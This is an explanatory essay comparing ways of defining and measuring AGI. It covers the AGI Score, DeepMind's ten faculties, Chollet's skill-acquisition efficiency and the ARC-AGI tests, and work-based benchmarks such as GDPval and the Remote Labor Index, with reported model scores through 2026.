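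Because of its poor vision, GPT-5 lost 6 points in Visual Processing, 3 in the visual part of Working Memory, and 2 on the picture puzzles. These account for 11 of the 43 points it was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the domains depend on one another and that many of their tests measure several abilities at once.

The test for hallucinations, or invented facts, includes a question about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there. A system gets all 4 points if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet, and none otherwise. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate at more than 30%. A later model that cut this to 6% would be far more reliable but would still get no points.

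GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's. A third of the gain came from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could not process images or sound. Reasoning improved more than any other domain, from 0 to 7 points. The speed score did not change. Both models were fast at reading, writing and arithmetic, but GPT-4 could not do the tests with images and sound, and GPT-5 did them slowly.

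The totals also depend on how the domains divide up human abilities. If storage and retrieval formed a single domain, as in older versions of CHC theory, and the resulting nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 would score 28%. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weights would be reasonable, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the equal-weight average. GPT-5 falls well short of 100% regardless of these choices, because it scored zero on several whole groups of tasks.

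### The zero for long-term memory

The clearest of these zeros is for Long-Term Memory Storage, where neither model earned a point. In one task, an examiner shows the system several cartoon aliens and names each one. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, the system sees an alien again and has to name it. In another task, a user tells the system to always use the Oxford comma. After a week's worth of experience, the examiner checks whether it still does so without a reminder. The second part of every test takes place in a new session, and the system may not use external tools such as internet search.

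These tasks are easy for most people, but a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. The model can use new information while it is in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, but loses it when a new session starts with an empty window. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They note that a system could score zero in this domain and 90% overall, yet still be severely limited, which is one reason they recommend publishing each domain's score along with the total.

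Users have found ways around the problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions": they use a system's strong ability to make up for a missing one. For example, a programmer might put an entire codebase into the context window so that the model can use working memory in place of long-term memory. This works for a while, but processing so much text is expensive, and relevant details can get lost in it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it can work for a job that takes weeks. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

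They describe internet search as another contortion. Looking up facts reduces a system's mistakes but hides how unreliably it recalls what it learned in training. It also hides the system's lack of memory for private events, such as last week's conversation with a user, which it can't find on the internet.

These arguments are strongest as a diagnosis of how a model works, and they do not show that every workaround will fail in practice. A person with a poor memory can do a job well by keeping good notes, and an AI system with well-organised notes might do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues rule out external tools in these tests, but they do not say whether a memory feature built into a product would count as one. A product that saves notes between sessions might therefore score zero with one examiner and several points with another.

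Khoja and Hiscott consider long-term memory the most uncertain of the remaining obstacles. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the other gaps, but think memory needs a breakthrough, perhaps comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He wrote in a note on a later repost of Khoja and Hiscott's essay that the newest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

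### No scores for 2026 models

Khoja's note did not include a new score, and there appear to be no published AGI Scores for models released in 2026. In August 2026 the project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Some of GPT-5's results are probably out of date. It scored zero for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with a card-sorting game whose rules change without warning. They describe this as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. A blog post by the consultancy Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, reports that leading models had scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the organisers' setup. An examiner might well give Astra the point for adaptation. Long-term memory may have changed less, since Forrester says Astra lost what it had learned during the games when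 the run ended.

The AGI Score also seems to have played little part in the argument over whether Astra was an AGI. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced on September 6 that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, but according to Forrester, he then argued from a different list of ten requirements, which he had set out in a bet.

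### The two lists compared

DeepMind's ten faculties overlap a good deal with the AGI Score's ten domains, but few match one to one. The table shows where the AGI Score tests the abilities in each faculty.

| DeepMind's faculty | Where the AGI Score tests it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visual Processing, Auditory Processing, Reading and Writing | The AGI Score has separate domains for sight and hearing |
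| Generation | Reading and Writing, Visual Processing, Auditory Processing, Speed | DeepMind includes moving a body or robot; the AGI Score includes making images |
| Attention | Parts of On-the-Spot Reasoning, Working Memory and Speed | The AGI Score has no domain for it |
| Learning | Mainly Long-Term Memory Storage | The AGI Score mostly tests learning that lasts into a new session |
| Memory | General Knowledge, Long-Term Memory Storage, Long-Term Memory Retrieval | One faculty corresponds to three domains |
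| Reasoning | On-the-Spot Reasoning, Mathematical Ability | The AGI Score gives mathematics its own domain |
| Metacognition | Part of Long-Term Memory Retrieval | The AGI Score has no domain for it |
| Executive functions | Working Memory, part of On-the-Spot Reasoning | DeepMind places working memory here |
| Problem solving | On-the-Spot Reasoning, Mathematical Ability, Visual Processing | DeepMind adds scientific discovery |
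| Social cognition | Parts of On-the-Spot Reasoning, General Knowledge and Visual Processing | The AGI Score has no domain for it |
| None | Speed | DeepMind measures speed alongside every faculty |

Many of these differences come from the research behind each list. Factor analysis uses variation in people's test scores, so it can only find abilities that the tests cover and on which people differ. The brain imaging and patient studies that Burnell and colleagues also used can identify a mental process even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

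Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, mention the control of attention in their definitions of both reasoning and working memory, but they assign no points for staying focused or ignoring distractions. An easily distracted system would probably lose points on other tasks, and the examiner would have to work out why.

Metacognition is harder to find in the AGI Score. Khoja and Hiscott point out that a model can do well on the hallucination test only if it recognises when it is unsure. A system must also notice when a question about a text cannot be answered from that text. But no task requires a system to estimate its chance of being right, choose how to study something new or find its own mistakes, all of which Burnell and colleagues list as parts of metacognition.

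Hendrycks and colleagues cover some social abilities. In one example, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Such questions about other people's beliefs are worth 2 points. Visual Processing includes recognising facial expressions, and General Knowledge includes a test of everyday moral judgement. However, there are no tests of cooperation, negotiation or persuasion, so a system could score 100% without being able to reach a compromise.

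The two lists would also measure learning differently. Suppose a chatbot works out the grammar of an invented language from a few examples but forgets it by the next session. In DeepMind's framework, it could do well in learning and badly in memory. On the AGI Score, it would get a zero for Long-Term Memory Storage and little credit for what it had learned within the session.

Working memory has its own domain in the AGI Score because it is one of the broad abilities of CHC theory, whereas Burnell and colleagues place it under executive functions. The AGI Score's domain is very wide and includes answering questions about a film up to three hours long, which DeepMind's framework would probably treat as a mixture of perception and memory. The Stroop ink-colour test is a common measure of executive functions, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it under Long-Term Memory Retrieval to measure how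 quickly a system can name things.

Because speed is one of the scored domains, the same model could earn a higher AGI Score on faster chips. It could also lose points by thinking for longer, since Hendrycks and colleagues count thinking time against the time limit. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting speed separately, but a system that takes a week to answer could then have an excellent cognitive profile.

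Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's sensors and moving parts. Their closest test to motor skills involves moving a virtual mouse. They give 3 points for creating images and videos, which Burnell and colleagues leave out of their list and describe as an ability that people lack. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that people usually need tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture, but they include the task as an indirect measure of imagination.

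### Coverage and comparison with people

The comparison supports the objection by Burnell and colleagues that the AGI Score does not cover the full breadth of human cognition, at least for metacognition, attention and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive. The examples are in English, the questions on popular culture lean toward the United States, and the knowledge tests cover only some subjects.

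The other objection, that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with people, is stronger. The AGI Score is not based on a single human sample, and its pass marks correspond to different levels of human ability. A system must match the average well-educated adult to earn a point for speed, but reach the 90th percentile to earn full marks for finding rules. Visual reasoning requires, among other things, a score above 80% on the SPACE benchmark, although Khoja and Hiscott report that people average 88.9% on part of it. Other pass marks are round numbers given without any human result for comparison.

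Hendrycks and colleagues also do not report an AGI Score for any person. They explain that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything the tests cover, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would score below 100%, perhaps well below, because few people could get top marks in two sciences, solve problems in advanced calculus and also score in the top tenth on Raven's puzzles. Without human totals, nobody can tell how far GPT-5's 57% was from a typical well-educated adult's score. Giving all the tests to a sample of people would show this, and also whether 100% is a reasonable threshold for AGI.

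Burnell and colleagues want held-out tests wherever possible, while many of the AGI Score's tests are public benchmarks. To guard against contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones, and they treat a good benchmark score as evidence of an ability rather than proof. This approach makes the score easier for outsiders to reproduce but leaves more to each examiner's judgement.

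Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all such people. They also distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, which could do nearly all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. The AGI Score is not meant to predict how much work a system will automate.

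## Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns new skills

The AGI Score and DeepMind's framework mainly measure what a system can do at the time of the test. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this reveals little about its intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The paper also introduced a set of visual puzzles, which grew into the ARC-AGI tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and holds yearly contests based on them.

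### Why skill alone can mislead

Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data, and that this hides how well a system copes with anything new. People who play chess well had to learn it using general abilities that would have served them in many other activities, so their skill is evidence of intelligence. A chess program can become just as good because its programmers built expert knowledge into it, or because it trained on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

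In the extreme case, a program could store the right move for every position in a game. It would play perfectly but fail if the rules changed slightly. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to win.

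Chollet concludes that evidence of a machine's intelligence has to come from how it acquires new skills across a broad range of tasks. In his view, no single skill can show that a machine is intelligent, however hard that skill is for people.

### The formula

Chollet turned this argument into a formula. In simplified form, each task adds this amount to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

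Skill is how well the system does the task after training. Priors are the relevant knowledge it had before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training, so repeating a lesson it has fully absorbed adds no experience. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the training. It is zero if the simplest solution that works in training also works in the test, and it approaches one if the test needs an almost entirely different solution.

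Chollet measures the last three quantities as shares of the information in the shortest computer program that does the task well. Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well contains 1,000 bits of information. Program A starts with 50 of those bits, including the fact that players take turns, and gets another 150 from watching a few games. Program B starts with 300, because its designers included expert strategies, and gets another 500 from a huge collection of games. Both programs then win 90% of their test games.

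| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Experience | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Result | 0.9 × 0.80 / 0.20 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.225 |

The two programs are equally skilled, but Program A's result is 16 times as high because it used a quarter of the information and the test went four times as far beyond what it could learn in training.

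These results are useful only for comparing systems on the same tasks, and they are not percentages. The full formula averages over many tasks and weights each by its value, so researchers who disagree about those values could rank the same systems differently. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on the foundation's website, reduces the definition to how quickly someone can learn new skills. This version is easier to remember but leaves out priors, so a program that started with half the answer built in would look like a fast learner.

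Nobody can calculate the formula for a real AI system. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, and outsiders rarely know what a developer used for training. Chollet therefore designed the puzzles to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the knowledge that a covered object still exists. The rules of each puzzle are meant to be new to every test-taker. If they are, a difference in scores should reflect a difference in learning ability. But if a developer has trained a system on thousands of similar puzzles, its score no longer shows how efficiently it learns.

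*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, also questions Chollet's definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, a doctor might be slow to learn new games but diagnose rare illnesses that colleagues miss. Chollet's formula would give the doctor little credit for a skill that took 40 years of practice, yet most people would call the doctor intelligent.

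### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to discover the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is to move the only red square in the grid next to the nearest grey square. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other puzzles helps little.

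ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complicated. Some puzzles require several steps in order, and in others a shape works as a symbol that determines what happens elsewhere in the grid. According to the foundation's technical report on the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

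The foundation wants its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, so it has to show that people can solve them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 people without special training and made sure that at least two of them had solved each puzzle.

This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not that most people can solve most of them. Morris, Altman and colleagues used a human average of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1. An AI system that scored 80% would be well above that average while still failing a fifth of a test that the foundation describes as easy for humans.

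### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, which it calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, rules or goal, and has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas.

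The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, since these would favour players with particular knowledge. The developers considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test applies Chollet's idea of measuring information by the length of a program.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and another 55 for its contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

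Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. It considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten completed every level at their first attempt, and it reports that six or more did so in many of the games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person who played all of them would probably not complete every one.

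### Relative Human Action Efficiency

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination by chance. Counting actions gives such a search a low score even if it eventually succeeds.

The metric is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's number as the human baseline, h. If there are two people in the middle, it uses the slower one. For an AI system that completes the level in a actions, and is no faster than the baseline, the score is:

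level score = (h / a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40. Its score is (20 / 40)², or 25%. Without squaring, it would be 50%, which the foundation considers too generous to a system that takes twice as many actions as a person. A level the system does not complete scores zero.

Later levels carry more weight because they require a fuller understanding of the game, while a system may complete the first level by luck. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5. The table continues the example.

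| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 56.25% | 1.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 1.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 4.315 |

The score for the game is 4.315 / 15, or about 29%, although the system completed four of the five levels. The system's score for the whole test is the average of its game scores.

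A system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which helps make up for slower levels. (The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* report gives a maximum of 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%.) The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which in the example is 10 / 15, or about 67%.

The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so a score of 100% means a system was about as efficient as a typical successful player. This is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

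RHAE also measures efficiency only by the number of actions. The foundation acknowledges that intelligence could involve efficiency with data, time, computing power and risk, but it uses the action count to stand for all of these. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system can reason for hours before each move without lowering its score. The foundation does publish the cost of each run beside the score because it considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

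One official run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. The human testers got through about nine games in a session, so the foundation paid them at most about $21 per game. These are different kinds of cost, but they show that a high score for action efficiency can leave out large differences in cost.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises a different objection, that a system can reason as efficiently as a person without reasoning well. A cautious player might spend ten extra moves checking a guess about the rules, while a reckless one acts on the same guess, happens to be right, and gets a higher score. Playing like a person also doesn't show that a system understands the game the way a person does. According to the paper, comparing systems with people is still useful because it reveals differences between players who all succeed.

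### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winning program in the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, largely by trying combinations of ready-made operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that the best contest entry reached 55.5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3-preview scored more than 75%, according to the news site The Decoder. o3-preview was an early reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The foundation took the result as evidence that such models had some fluid intelligence, since years of making ordinary language models larger had barely raised their scores.

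| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI (contest) | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3-preview | Over 75% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC (contest) | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model (contest) | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
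| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The foundation released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system, Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%. Contest entries have to run offline with limited computing power, which partly explains why commercial models reached similar scores earlier. According to the company IntuitionLabs, models from OpenAI and Google had reached 83% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by about March 2026.

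The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table are for commercial models under the foundation's standard setup. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score at the March launch was 0.51%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%.

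GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. Chollet's argument predicts this kind of contrast between great skill in a field with plenty of training material and little success at unfamiliar games. But the score also depended on the test conditions. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

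GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September. The earlier best was nearly 8%, not the 1% or so that Forrester gave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. When Astra used more reasoning, it scored higher and also cost less to run, because it finished the games in fewer actions. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

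By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. Several models have scored between 97% and 100% with a different harness (the software that manages a model's memory and calls during a test). The team Tufa Labs has the best score in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, 72.56%, and no one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### High scores and efficient learning

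Under Chollet's definition, a high score shows intelligence only if the system learned the rules during the test. The foundation suspects that this did not always happen with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. After millions of such puzzles, few patterns in the real test would be new to the model. In Chollet's formula, the model would have more experience and the generalisation difficulty would be lower, so the model's score could rise without any gain in intelligence.

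The foundation found clear evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen ARC-AGI material in training. When the foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that named neither the test nor the colour each number stood for. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. This exposure is unsurprising because many ARC-AGI puzzles are public, and the evidence does not show how much the material helped.

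ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder because its private games differ from the public ones. The foundation also tries to keep systems built specially for the test off its official leaderboard. But it cannot inspect how companies train their models, and public examples have been available since the July 2025 preview. Given how Astra played, the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months probably reflects a real improvement in learning unfamiliar games. Practice on similar games may also have contributed, but how much is unknown.

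Some researchers use the puzzles in a way closer to Chollet's definition, by limiting what a system knows beforehand. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that started with no training, learned from about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half, and solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes large language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles.

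Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

By Chollet's definition, either system could in principle be more intelligent than a commercial model that scores twice as high. But the comparison would have to account for the knowledge their designers built in. Case and Danger gave their program ready-made detectors for core knowledge. These count as a prior, although people have the same knowledge. Nobody has worked out the full formula for any of these systems, so the leaderboard still ranks them by skill, with cost as a rough guide to efficiency.

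### The residual gap

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard, and it does not claim that solving one of them would amount to AGI. The gap, which the *ARC-AGI-3* report calls "definitionally a moving target", changes as systems improve, and the foundation builds a new test for what remains.

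One objection is that such a series can never show that AGI has arrived, because each success leads to a harder test. AI researchers have a similar complaint, which they call the "AI effect", that whenever a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, critics decide that it didn't.

Chollet answered this complaint in 2019, arguing that people who make it confuse the process of intelligence with its product. A chess program is the product of its programmers' intelligence, and its victories do not show that it could have learned the game as they did. People who have always admired chess players can therefore doubt that the program is intelligent without contradicting themselves.

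This is a good defence of the definition, which has stayed much the same since 2019 while the tests have changed. It also implies that if AI systems could learn anything as efficiently as people, nobody could build another test that people found easy and AI found hard. But failing to think of such a test would not prove that none existed.

The objection is stronger when the scores are used to measure progress. In March 2026, versions of GPT-5.4 scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Taken alone, the first score makes AGI seem close and the second makes it seem very far away. The scores are not on a common scale, and the second is low partly because the foundation looks for tasks that current systems cannot do, so they will almost always do badly at first. A new test can identify a weakness, but its first scores cannot show how many others remain.

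The games also test only a small part of the foundation's own definition, which covers "any skill a human can" learn. They are silent, turn-based and mostly solvable in a few minutes. They do not test whether a system could learn to nurse a patient, speak a new language or run a business, or whether it remembers anything afterwards.

The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The foundation had seen in 2026 that AI systems could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. It gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example.

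A test of invention will be harder to score than a puzzle with one correct answer, which is partly why DeepMind left creativity out of its ten faculties. The foundation will also need tasks that ordinary people can do if it wants to keep its rule that the tests are easy for humans. Few people have ever produced an important new idea, so a test that required one would not measure the gap between AI and a typical person.

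### Comparison with DeepMind's framework

DeepMind's framework gives far less weight than Chollet does to the abilities he considers central. Learning is one of its ten faculties. Fluid reasoning, which the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are designed to test, is one item within another faculty, problem solving.

The two approaches also treat knowledge in opposite ways. Suppose a model has absorbed a medical library during training and answers medical questions better than most people. Under DeepMind's framework, this knowledge raises the model's result for memory, however much training it took. Chollet's formula counts the relevant knowledge as experience, and the more of it the model needed to reach a given level of skill, the lower its result.

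Now suppose another system knows no medicine but could learn it from the same textbooks and cases as a student, and just as quickly. It would do badly on DeepMind's tests of knowledge. But if it could learn everything else as efficiently, it would meet the foundation's definition of AGI before studying any medicine. A hospital that needed help today would prefer the trained model, while one that expected its work to change might prefer the fast learner.

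Burnell and colleagues object that Chollet's work covers too little of human cognition. This is a fair criticism of the ARC-AGI tests, which do not examine social understanding, for instance. It applies less to his definition, because a system that could learn any human skill efficiently could also learn to negotiate or to judge its own confidence. But it is hard to test whether a system can learn so broadly, since success at small games is weak evidence that it could learn to negotiate.

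ARC-AGI-3 could still help DeepMind fill the gap in tests of learning, since its private games already meet several of DeepMind's requirements. The games are held out, vary in difficulty, and have been played by people as well as AI systems. To convert a system's score into a percentile, DeepMind would need results from a representative sample of people, including those who failed. It would also need simpler tasks, because a system that had learned a game's rules might still lose through poor perception or planning.

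## Definitions based on the work a system can do

Work-based definitions count a system as an AGI once it can do enough of the work that people do. They disregard how quickly it learned its skills and how it ranks in memory and attention, which an employer may not care about either as long as the system does the job.

### The case for judging AI by its work

The best argument for these definitions is that AI affects society through the work it does. A system that can do an accountant's job better and more cheaply than an accountant can change wages and employment, even if it would rank near the bottom in social cognition. It will have much more effect than a system that ranks above the median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties but can't finish a set of accounts.

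A list of faculties may also omit something that real work requires. To make a video advertisement, a freelancer has to interpret the client's brief, keep the characters looking the same from scene to scene, match the pictures to the voiceover and deliver a working file. Researchers do not know whether ten separate scores cover everything this takes. Having a system make the advertisement tests all of it, and lets the system work in its own way, for instance by using written notes instead of the long-term memory that the AGI Score requires.

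High scores on other tests do not guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. An earlier round had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average score of 65%, though eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests that models do better on benchmarks than at real work partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

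### OpenAI's charter

The best-known work-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because a system must work largely on its own and outperform people, not just match them.

However, the charter does not specify how to measure "most". Imagine an economy with 60 manual workers who each earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who each earn $80,000. A system that outperformed every office worker would cover 40% of the jobs but 64% of the pay, so it would meet the definition only if "most" refers to pay rather than jobs. The charter also leaves open whether the system has to outperform typical workers or the best ones.

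The definition was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the company does not appear to have replaced it since. It may matter less to OpenAI than it once did. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but did not define the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), an article on the news site heise online, described the new principles as a shift of attention from the future toward the present.

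Researchers also disagree about what evidence would show that a system meets such a definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared several families of AGI definitions and concluded that the economic one cannot be used to judge whether a system is AGI without evidence that AI is replacing human labour. But this evidence could appear years after AI becomes able to do the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and propose testing directly whether AI can do the work.

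### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mainly of digital tasks. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

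Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation grade a model by comparing its product with the professional's, without being told which is which, and deciding which is better. Graders may have recognised some models' work, since Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name. The main result is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score 50% if there were no ties and more if there were, because ties count in its favour.

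Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025 on the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public, with 47.6%. By this measure it came close to the professionals. But the judgements are partly subjective, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

Newer results compare models only with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses Elo, a system from chess that turns the results of many pairings into ratings on a single scale. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830. These differences are within the margin of error.

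The scale rates its reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. On a standard Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The ratings do not show how often Opus 5.5 would beat a professional, because no person has a rating. They also cannot be compared with ratings from before September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the scale's reference point.

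### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, mostly collected from people who had done the work for clients on the platform Upwork. They include architectural plans, product designs, animations and video games. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on each project, and the median price was $200.

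The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

| System | Automation rate | Equivalent number of the 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
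| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

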